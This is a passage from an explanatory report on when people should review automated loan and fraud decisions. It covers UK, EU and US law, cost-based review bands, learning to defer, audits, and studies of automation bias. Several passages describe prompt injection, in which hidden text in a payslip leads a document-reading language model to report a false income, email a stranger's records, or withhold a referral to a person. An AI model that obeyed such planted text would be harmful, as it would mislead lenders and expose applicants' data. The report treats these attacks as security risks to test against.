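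The main argument for the new rule is that companies no longer have to prove automation is necessary and can spend reviewers' time on people who object. The old rule also gave companies a reason to add an employee who approved everything, to avoid the ban. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the UK regulator describes the new rule as a right of challenge with safeguards.

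Campaigners such as the Open Rights Group opposed the change while it was before Parliament. A right of challenge helps only those who know about it and have the time and confidence to use it. Someone who needs money urgently may apply to a more expensive lender instead of challenging a refusal. The act also lets a minister define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, subject to Parliament's approval. A future government could therefore weaken the safeguards by declaring that a brief check is enough.

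For the lender's loan decisions, UK and EU law differ less than is often claimed. If the lender uses the contract exception in the EU, applicants there also get human review only on request. But in the EU the lender must still justify automating the decision at all, and UK applicants have lost that protection.

### When human involvement is meaningful

Both systems need a way to tell a reviewer who actually assesses a decision from one who only signs it. The UK regulator has published the more detailed test. The Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as that regulator on 30 September 2026 (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*). It still uses the initials ICO.

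Under the test in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- consider the relevant data behind the decision.

The person should apply these criteria to every case, and the company should record the person's role. The ICO also asks companies to consider how much a decision relies on profiling, because reviewers find complex profiles hard to challenge.

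Several checks the lender might consider human review would fail this test. If an officer examines one in 20 refusals, the other 19 are still solely automated. If an officer confirms the income on a payslip and the model then decides the application, the officer has only supplied data. An officer who needs a manager's permission to depart from the score may lack the necessary authority.

An officer who reads only the language model's summary may not have considered the relevant data, so opening the original documents helps the officer comply with the law and detect an injection.

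The law on automated decisions doesn't cover some simple rules. In the ICO's example, a business decides which payment cards to accept and its software applies that choice, so the software isn't making a separate decision about a person. A fraud score is different because it evaluates how someone has behaved.

The ICO distinguishes human *involvement* before a decision from human *intervention* after one. Its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) covers intervention, in which a person requests a review of an automated decision. Reviewers should have the original data and any new evidence, and they must be able to change the result. The company should also study the outcomes, because frequent reversals may mean the model is faulty.

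The explanation must concern the particular case. For a loan, the ICO suggests stating what data the company processed, the period the data covered and the risk factors the system identified. When the company announces the decision, it should explain how to challenge it. It must act on a challenge without undue delay and within one month, which it can extend by two months for complex cases or multiple requests. A month is too long for somebody who can't access their wages, so the lender should treat it as a legal limit and aim to review account freezes the same day.

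All these details come from a draft dated 31 March 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the old guidance stays available until the ICO finishes the new version. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO had planned to finish it in summer 2026, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes it as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

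The final wording could change, but the main idea probably won't. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, the November report repeats that some human involvement does not necessarily take a decision outside the rules. Guidance is also needed because the ICO (2026) found evidence, in its draft impact assessment, that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

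### Reasons without review in the United States

By contrast, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US federal law, requires lenders to explain credit refusals whether a person or a model made the decision. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the result. If it refuses credit, it must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them.

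The reasons a lender gives must be the main ones it actually used. Under the regulation, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. "Income too low for the amount requested" is specific enough to use if income was a main reason. The regulation has no exception for complex models, so a lender that can't identify its model's reasons is not excused.

If a credit bureau's report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires another notice. In it, the lender has to name the bureau and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors. A successful dispute corrects the file but doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider the loan.

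Neither act gives applicants a general right to human review of a refusal. The nurse who has just moved from abroad could learn that a lack of credit history caused the refusal and still have nobody to ask to review the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act normally doesn't cover freezing an ordinary deposit account, because that isn't a credit decision. Other banking laws protect customers against unauthorised payments but don't give them a general right to human review of a freeze.

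California has adopted rules on automated decisions under its privacy law, and companies already using automated systems for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a company needs a person who can interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision, which is similar to the British test.

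A company covered by the rules must tell people before it uses the technology and, on request, explain the technology's logic and the outcome. It must normally let them opt out, but it can instead offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The covered services include lending and bank accounts, but California's privacy law exempts personal information that is subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. The exemption covers most of the data a bank uses to decide on a personal loan, so the rules will help fewer borrowers than their wording suggests.

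Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. As enacted, it would require a company to give its main reasons for an adverse decision, let the person correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, provide an appeal with human review. The governor signed it while asking for changes, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026 so they could revise it. Because its text and start date have been unsettled, the lender should check the current version before designing an appeal process around the 2024 one.

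### A refused loan and a frozen account

The table compares the two decisions when the lender's models make them without meaningful human involvement.

| Law | Refusing a loan | Freezing an account for suspected fraud |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Banned without an exception. Information about the logic and, normally, human review on request | The same if the freeze has a significant effect |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive | Explanation and human review on request, even if a loan officer took part | Not covered |
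| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | Trained people must oversee the system, but need not review every case | Fraud detection is outside the high-risk category for credit |
| UK: 2025 act | Allowed with safeguards. Explanation of the decision, and human review on request | The same if the freeze has a significant effect |
| US: federal credit law | Specific reasons, but no general right to human review | Normally not covered |
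| California, by January 2027 | Notice, and an opt-out or human appeal, but most bank loan data is exempt | Similar duties may apply, with the same exemption |

These rules generally don't require a person to approve every loan refusal in advance. The lender can have officers decide some cases, such as those where errors would be expensive, and offer review on request for the rest.

### Duties to test security

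The law on testing is less specific than the law on review. Article 32 of the GDPR, which the UK has kept, requires companies to secure personal data in proportion to the risk, including, where appropriate, by regularly testing their security measures. If hidden text in a payslip could make the lender's original language model email a stranger's records, a security test that covers only passwords and servers misses an obvious danger.

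Article 15 of the AI Act addresses attacks on AI more directly. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, output or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. The attacks it lists include inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. It doesn't use the term "prompt injection", but a hidden instruction that makes a model report the wrong income for an applicant seems to fit that description.

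Like the other high-risk duties, Article 15 will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and won't apply to the fraud model while that model stays outside the high-risk list. It is less clear whether Article 15 covers the language model that reads payslips, because the lender could argue that this model only prepares data for the system that assesses creditworthiness. It would be safer to test the language model and the scoring model as one system, because a false income goes straight into the score.

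Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and many other financial companies to run a testing programme for their computer systems. All but the smallest companies must test the systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year, use independent testers and fix any problems found. Companies selected by supervisors must also have testers imitate real attackers against their live systems at least every three years.

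This law covers systems based on their importance to the business, so it can apply to the fraud model as well as the language model. But it doesn't specify what text a bank should hide in a payslip to test for prompt injection. A company could pay for a thorough yearly test of its network that includes no injection attempts.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule applies to many lenders that are not banks. Most of them must arrange a penetration test every year and look for known vulnerabilities at least every six months, unless they have effective continuous monitoring. The rule doesn't prescribe tests for prompt injection.

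The official documents that discuss prompt injection in detail include the NIST taxonomy and David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Both are advice and create no legal duty for the lender. They could still matter after a data leak, because Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to take account of the state of the art, and a lender would find it hard to claim that it had not been warned about instructions hidden in documents.

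The UK may soon set more specific expectations. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the regulator asked companies about the security of AI agents, the logs they keep and who is legally responsible for their use of personal data. The answers will feed into the statutory code. Until that code exists, the lender has to base its test schedule on its own assessment of what an attacker could do, with the yearly tests in EU law as a minimum.

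## Choosing which cases a person should review

Where the law lets the lender choose which cases to review, the lender still can't have a person check every case before the customer hears the result, because the payment-fraud model scores every payment from every current account. One way to choose is to review a case when the expected cost of the review, including the mistakes the reviewer will still make, is lower than the expected cost of the best automatic decision.

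### A band of uncertain payments

Suppose the fraud model estimates that a payment has a probability p of being fraudulent. A missed fraud costs the lender 400, a wrongly blocked payment costs 15, and a review costs 6 in an analyst's time. The analyst is right 90% of the time, on fraudulent and honest payments alike. The expected costs are:

- Allow the payment automatically: 400p
- Block it automatically: 15(1 − p)
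- Review it: 6 + 0.1 × [400p + 15(1 − p)], which equals 7.5 + 38.5p

Review is cheaper than allowing the payment when p is above 7.5/361.5, or about 2.1%, and cheaper than blocking it when p is below 7.5/53.5, or about 14%. Between these two values, review is the cheapest option. When p is 1%, allowing the payment costs 4 on average, which is less than the analyst's time. At 40%, blocking costs 9 and review costs about 23, mainly because the analyst would release one fraud in ten.

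A missed fraud costs about 27 times as much as a wrong block, so allowing and blocking a payment have the same expected cost when the chance of fraud is about 3.6%. Payments near that point are the hardest to decide. The band excludes 50%, even though the model's prediction is least certain there, because the lender should clearly block a payment with a 50% chance of fraud.

The rule also works for groups of payments. In the earlier example of 100,000 payments, the model flagged 1,089, of which 90 (8.3%) were fraudulent. Blocking them all would cost 14,985 in wrong blocks. Having the analyst review them all would cost about 11,630, made up of 6,534 for the reviews, 1,500 for wrong blocks and 3,600 for nine released frauds.

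If an analyst is right only 70% of the time, no payment is worth reviewing. Review would be better than allowing the payment only if the probability were above 3.7%, and better than blocking it only if the probability were below 3.4%, which can't both be true. At these costs, review is worthwhile only if the analyst is right at least 71% of the time, so the lender needs to measure its analysts' accuracy.

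### Whose losses count

Suppose the lender freezes the whole account instead of blocking one payment, and a wrong freeze costs the customer 2,000 in missed rent, fees and lost work. The cost of an automatic freeze becomes 2,000(1 − p), which moves the band for the 90% analyst.

| Cost of a wrong block or freeze | Reviewer is right | Allow automatically | Review | Block or freeze automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
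| 15 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 2.1% to 14% | Above 14% |
| 15 | 70% | Below 3.6% | Never | Above 3.6% |
| 2,000 | 90% | Below 37% | 37% to 97.5% | Above 97.5% |

The model's scores are the same in all three rows, so the stakes and the quality of the reviewer matter as much as the model's confidence. A lender that picks a review band by intuition, such as "everything between 40% and 60%", will probably choose the wrong one for both payments and freezes.

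The last row counts the customer's loss, which the lender doesn't pay. If a wrong freeze costs the lender only 15 and it ignores the customer's loss, it will use the first row and automatically freeze any account with a fraud probability above 14%. At a probability of 50%, half of those customers are honest, and when their losses are included, an automatic freeze costs 1,000 on average, compared with 126 for a review.

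The lender's managers have to decide whose losses count, because no calculation can settle it. They should write the decision down; otherwise, the analyst who builds the cost table will probably include only the costs in the lender's accounts. For a decision with serious effects, there is a good case for counting the customer's loss in full, since the customer has no part in setting the threshold.

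With a lower edge of 37%, the lender would leave open accounts that have a one-in-three chance of fraud. The edge is this high because the example gives the analyst only two choices and assumes that the analyst wrongly freezes 10% of honest accounts, at a cost of 2,000 each. If a more careful analyst wrongly froze 2% of honest accounts and missed 18% of frauds, the band would start at 12.5%. The lender therefore needs both error rates for each reviewer, because two reviewers with an overall accuracy of 90% can differ in the error rate that matters most. The lender should also consider milder actions, such as holding one payment while the rest of the account stays open.

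### From the reject option to learning to defer

The cost rule comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine named no character. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rejection rule and how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general rule that a model should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from rejecting the case.

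Chow's rule uses a fixed cost for rejection. If the lender set this cost at 6, for the analyst's time, it would review payments between 1.5% and 60%. The upper limit should be 14% for an analyst who is right 90% of the time, because a fixed cost of 6 leaves out the cost of the analyst's mistakes.

Some organisations can't weigh rejections against errors on a single scale, for example because they measure errors in patients harmed and reviews in hours. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives. The organisation can set the highest error rate it will accept on automatic decisions and automate as many cases as possible, or set the share of cases it must automate and make the error rate as low as possible. They prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to rank cases by expected loss and reject those above a cutoff. A lender that knows only that its analysts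 can review 200 payments a day could start by sending them the 200 with the highest expected loss. It would do better to rank payments by how much loss each review is expected to prevent, because analysts make mistakes too.

All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the model assigns a 1% chance of fraud to payments of which 4% are fraudulent, the lender will allow them at an average cost of 16, although a review would have cost about 9. The lender should check regularly that about 4% of the payments scored at 4% turn out to be fraudulent.

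Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty for passing a case to a person with the reviewer's expected errors, and called the method learning to defer. They show that it reduces to the reject option when the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every case. In their example, a model is bad at spotting a rare melanoma that lacks pigment. Under the reject option, it would pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

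The same reasoning applies to fairness. If a reviewer is biased against a group, Madras and colleagues argue that a less biased model should defer that group's cases less often. The model has reason to defer more often when the reviewer may have information it lacks, such as what a customer said on the phone. To use the method, the lender needs records of how its reviewers did on different kinds of cases, which a new team won't have.

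### Sharing out the reviewers' time

Learning to defer can produce an impossible plan. If one analyst is better than the model and every colleague on every case, the best choice for each case is to send it to that analyst. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, address this for fraud alerts with a system called DeCCaF. It works in three steps:

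1. One model estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to decide that case correctly. It learns from past alerts that only one analyst reviewed, which is the kind of record a company usually has.
3. Software takes a batch of alerts, such as a day's work, and finds the assignment with the best expected result that keeps every analyst within a limit.

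Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested DeCCaF on a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones. About 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these between a classifier and nine simulated analysts. Across six scenarios with different alert rates and costs, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average.

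In one scenario, a wrong refusal cost 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, fairly close to the lender's ratio of 15 to 400. Refusing every flagged application cost the equivalent of 4.79 missed frauds per 100 alerts. Using the classifier alone reduced this to 4.58, assigning cases at random to the analysts and the classifier to 4.0, an earlier learning-to-defer method to 3.63, and DeCCaF to 3.4. So more than half of DeCCaF's improvement over refusing every application came from using the analysts at all, and the rest came from how it assigned the cases.

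The benefit of using analysts comes partly from the experiment's design, because Alves and colleagues simulated analysts whose decisions carried a lower average penalty than refusing every flagged application. Real analysts may not do as well. In the scenario with few alerts and a very small penalty for wrong refusals, DeCCaF did about as well as random assignment, and its estimates of which decisions the analysts would get right were no better than chance. A lender with a small team could reasonably begin with random assignment and keep good records.

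Assigning cases by software can also be unfair to analysts. If the software sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise, and a manager may wrongly conclude that the analyst is performing poorly. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare analysts on similar work. These cases would also show when an analyst's performance changes.

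The best threshold for referring a case also depends on the length of the queue, because each referral takes an expert's time and delays later cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a language model that can pass its answers to experts who may already have a backlog. If a busy afternoon raises the lender's real cost of a review from 6 to 10, the band for ordinary payments narrows from 2.1–14% to 3.2–6.5%. At a cost of about 11.6, it disappears. The lender can accept this for blocked payments that cost 15 each, but whether a customer with a frozen account gets a review shouldn't depend on the backlog.

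### Triggers that a score misses

The cost rule depends on p, which covers only what the model can estimate from its inputs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons why a model may be wrong. A case is ambiguous if similar cases in the past had different outcomes, and novel if the model has seen few cases like it. Common models such as logistic regression, decision trees and standard neural networks learn where to draw the line between outcomes but not which cases are common, so their confidence can reveal an ambiguous case but not a novel one.

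The nurse who has just moved from abroad is a novel case. The default-risk model may give her a very high probability of default without indicating that its training data included few applicants like her. The lender can add a filter that compares each application with the training data and sends unusual ones to a loan officer. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any model, including one already in use. However, it can't identify which unusual cases the model gets wrong, so it will refer some unnecessarily. A simple rule that refers anyone without a local credit history would be enough for the nurse, and the filter is for cases that nobody thought to write a rule for. People with unusual lives would wait longer for an answer, so the lender should review these cases quickly.

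Because some harm is irreversible, the lender has reason to consider the action as well as the score when choosing cases for review. The cost table uses averages, and an average of 2,000 may include one customer who loses a home. The lender could require a review before it closes any account, or before it freezes an account that receives wages for more than a few hours. Acting too slowly can also cause irreversible harm, because money sent to a thief may be impossible to recover. A short automatic hold gives an analyst time to review the case before either kind of harm occurs.

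The default-risk model receives only one income figure, so its score can't reflect a conflict between documents. The software that compares incomes should therefore refer any case with conflicting figures to a person, whatever the score.

Cases of suspected injection should also go to a person, who needs to open the original document. The system should hold any other action that depends on that document until the review ends. The lender shouldn't rely on the language model that read the document to refer the case, because hidden text that can change an income figure may also keep the model from making the referral.

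A challenge by the person affected is new evidence. Suppose the lender automatically blocks 100 payments, each with a 20% probability of fraud, so 80 are honest. If 48 of the honest customers complain but only two of the 20 fraudsters do, the probability of fraud among those who complain falls from 20%, which is above the review band, to 4%, which is inside it. The lender would therefore have a financial reason to review these cases even if the law did not require it to review some of them. It should verify the identity of anyone who complains, since a thief who has taken over an account can complain too.

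### Confident and wrong

Many companies send a case for review only when the model's confidence is low, so an attacker can easily avoid review by raising that confidence. Suppose an applicant's true income of 2,100 would give an 18% probability of default, and the lender sends such cases to a loan officer. Hidden text in the payslip makes the language model enter 5,100 instead. Given the higher income, the default-risk model estimates a 3% probability with high confidence, and the lender approves the loan automatically.

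A novelty filter probably wouldn't help, because many applicants earn 5,100. Hendrickx and colleagues list inputs designed to mislead a model as a possible cause of novelty, but a careful attacker will choose a value that looks ordinary.

The lender could instead have the language model read the payslip several times and check whether the figures agree. Saketos and colleagues describe this as a common measure of confidence, but warn that high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The payslip attack in the lender's tests worked in nine of 20 attempts. At that rate, three readings would disagree about 74% of the time. But if an attack works on 95% of readings, all three will show the same false figure about 86% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to refer a case, but the lender still needs its independent check on income because agreement is weak evidence that the figure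 is correct.

### Auditing automatic decisions at random

Every trigger described so far selects cases that somebody expected to be difficult. The lender also has to check a random sample of automatic decisions to find out what the triggers miss.

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), a dataset for research on fraud review, shows how much fraud a system can miss if people see only its alerts. The paper's model flagged 5% of honest account applications and caught 57.9% of fraudulent ones. Usually, analysts decide the flagged cases and the software accepts the rest, so 42% of the frauds would never reach an analyst. Models trained on this data are also more likely to raise false alerts about clients aged 50 or over than about younger clients.

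A loan officer could audit the lender's document reader by comparing a random 1% of payslips with the figures in the form. With 50,000 applications a year and one payslip each, that is 500 payslips. If the reader makes ordinary copying mistakes on 2% of them, the officer will find about ten, enough to notice a problem. But the lender expects only about 36 injection attempts a year, and a 1% sample would usually include none of them. Random audits can't replace red-teaming because, although they measure common errors well, they are bad at finding rare attacks.

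Blocked payments are harder to audit because the company never finds out whether they were fraudulent. Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payment company Stripe lets through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked, then waits to see which ones customers report as fraud. The wait can be two months.

In Manapat's example, a model scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 with the highest scores. The company allows 5% of these, or 5,000, and 4,000 of them are fraudulent. Each allowed payment represents 20 of the 100,000, so the company can estimate that 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments had low scores and went through. The model therefore catches about 89% of all fraud, and 80% of the payments it blocks are fraudulent.

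The same sample is useful for training. If the company trains its next model only on payments that went through, the training data will contain very little of the fraud that the old model was good at blocking. In Manapat's example, a retrained model does much worse for this reason, although people might blame fraudsters for changing their methods. The company can correct this by counting each randomly allowed payment 20 times in training.

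Allowing payments at the same rate for every score wastes money, because a payment with the highest score is almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat suggests allowing many payments that score near the threshold and very few that score at the top, then weighting each by one divided by its chance of being allowed, so that a payment with a 20% chance counts five times. A company can set a monthly budget for the fraud it lets through this way. The lender could do the same with small payments, if it refunds any customer who loses money.

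### Applicants who never got the loan

In credit, outcomes are missing for the applicants who were refused. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that it arises because the data for judging a new system come from decisions made under the old one.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that a lender that tests its model only on accepted customers will overestimate its accuracy, because an earlier model chose those customers as safe. The problem also affects checks for discrimination. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that most methods for making a model fairer cannot handle the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. For example, a model might appear to treat newcomers from abroad fairly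 because the lender has data only on the few it accepted.

Lenders often try to guess the missing outcomes, which is called reject inference. The simplest method is to use the old model to label refused applicants as likely to repay or default, then train a new model on these labels. Mistakes in the old model can then pass into the new one. Lenders can also group refused applicants by score and assume that these applicants are riskier than accepted customers with the same score, but the lenders have to guess how much riskier.

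Kozodoi and colleagues could test such methods properly because they had data from a real lender that had approved some loans at random. They found that reject inference improves a model only modestly. They had more success measuring accuracy by combining the known outcomes of accepted customers with many simulated outcomes for refused ones. Using this measure to decide what share of applicants to accept raised estimated profit by about 8%.

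Human review can make it harder to correct for the missing data. If a lender decides applications using only recorded facts, a statistician can partly correct for the selection. Kozodoi and colleagues note that this stops working when staff overrule the score for reasons that aren't in the model's data, such as a court judgment over a debt. Staff should therefore record the facts behind each decision as well as the decision.

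An officer who audits refused applications can find a wrongly copied income or an unread letter, but the lender can find out who would have repaid only by lending to them. It could make 200 small loans to randomly chosen applicants just below its approval threshold. Suppose the model predicts that 20% of them will default and only 16 people, or 8%, do. That would be strong evidence that the model overestimates this group's risk, and the lender could lower its threshold. But a loan that somebody can't repay harms the borrower as well as the lender. The lender should exclude applicants who clearly couldn't afford the payments, as the law may require, even though it will then learn nothing about them.

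### Decisions that should always go to a person

Some people reject the cost rule for the most serious decisions. They argue that somebody who loses access to their money is owed a hearing by a person who can take responsibility, and that the value of this hearing can't be expressed in money. They can also argue that the company that benefits from automation usually chooses the numbers, and that its estimates are least reliable for rare, severe harm because it has the fewest past cases to learn from.

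But a person's involvement doesn't guarantee a better decision. If the analyst who is right 90% of the time checked all 100,000 payments in the earlier example, and made mistakes at the same rate on all of them, they would block about 9,990 honest payments, compared with 999 blocked by the model alone. The reviews would cost 600,000. Analysts with that many cases would also have less time for the few that need careful work.

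This reply is convincing for ordinary payments, but much less so for long account freezes, which are rarer. At a fraud probability of 99%, the cost rule favours an automatic freeze, with an expected cost of 20. A review would cost about 48, mostly because the analyst would wrongly release some fraudsters. Sending every such case to a person therefore costs about 28 more per case, or 8,400 a year for 300 freezes. A lender can reasonably pay that so that nobody loses access to their account for long without a person reviewing the case. The reviews would also protect the lender if the model's 99% estimate were wrong for some group of customers.

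The lender should keep a short list of decisions that a person must review. It might include closing an account, keeping one frozen beyond the first few hours, and refusing to lift a freeze after the customer has objected. Only decisions that harm the customer need this review. Software can still place the first short hold when a theft seems to be in progress, and release the money as soon as the customer proves the payment was genuine.

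## How well people catch wrong decisions, and how to organise review

The lender's short list guarantees some customers a human reviewer, but this helps them only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that come from automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag. A loan officer who refuses the nurse from abroad because of her low score makes an error of commission, while an analyst who overlooks a theft because no alert appeared makes an error of omission.

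### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to find fraud among people who had received unemployment benefits. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, explains how it worked. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with benefit claims and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two didn't match. If the claimant failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 by post, MiDAS found fraud by default. Some multiple-choice answers also produced a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant indicated that the mistake was unintentional. The penalty could be four times the overpaid amount, and the agency could take it from tax refunds and wages.

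The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every fraud finding from this period that nobody had appealed, and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

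Many accounts give an error rate of 93% instead. That figure comes from an earlier, partial review, in which the state cleared 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 85% figure covers more cases and is the better estimate of the computer's error rate.

The table doesn't establish that investigators halved the error rate, because cases weren't assigned to them at random and they may have received cases in which fraud was more likely to begin with. It does show that roughly 9,900 fraud findings involving an investigator were still reversed on review. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal doesn't mean that the claimant was owed the money. MiDAS had no way to determine intent.

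The investigators could have asked that question, but the court found that staff applied the same decision rules as the software. A person following a rule that an unanswered questionnaire means fraud will reach the same result as a computer. In one plaintiff's file, employees' names appear beside every relevant step but one. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an address where, by her account, she no longer lived. It didn't send another when she updated her address, and then found that she had committed fraud. She won her appeal in 2017.

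The staff also worked from the same bad data. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave the reasons for reversals when the agency was about halfway through the cases with staff involvement. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had spread a claimant's wages evenly over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks of unemployment. An investigator who saw only the weekly figure would have had no reason to doubt it.

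A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review the software's recommendations, but proposed requiring a manager's approval only when the examiner disagreed. The firm wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Under its proposal, an examiner with doubts would have had more work and a manager to convince.

### Professionals with fair and unfair advice

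We can't tell from Michigan's records what the investigators would have decided without the software. Researchers can test how advice affects decisions by giving similar people different advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment, run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany.

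First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the two groups with a model which kind they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

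The warning made no measurable difference, and the professionals followed both models equally often. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led professionals to discriminate against both women and Italians.

Yet even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the models' advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the result algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to rely on a model, rather than automation bias. The professionals still relied on the models enough to absorb the models' prejudice.

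In interviews afterwards about how they decide at work, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. This suggests a lender can't leave fairness to each officer's conscience if its own targets conflict with fairness. However, the experiment used brief profiles and artificial tasks, and officers may behave differently with real files and customers.

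### People and models together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so their results mostly describe models older than today's language models. They measured differences in standard deviations so that tests with different scales could be compared.

On average, people working with a model did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Where people were better than the model, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but where the model was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

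Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | Model alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one also can't tell which of the model's answers to reject.

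The problem persists with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, using 420 papers. People working with a model again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the model by itself, the combination did 0.35 worse than the person or the model, whichever did better alone. Combinations did better when people and the model handled different parts of the task. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. But the overall pattern matches the 2024 one, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies.

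Both analyses include many experiments on people with little reason to try hard. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine hired online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias had experts doing work like their own. The lender's officers should therefore do better than the average participant if the lender gives them cases they understand.

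### Doctors with language models

The best recent studies of experts come from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease. Each doctor answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy over 736 answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 of their own mistakes but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

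According to the published counts, the model was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so it did better alone than the doctors did with its help. If we treat the doctors as reviewers of the model, they caught 31 of its 92 wrong answers and rejected 67 of its 644 right ones.

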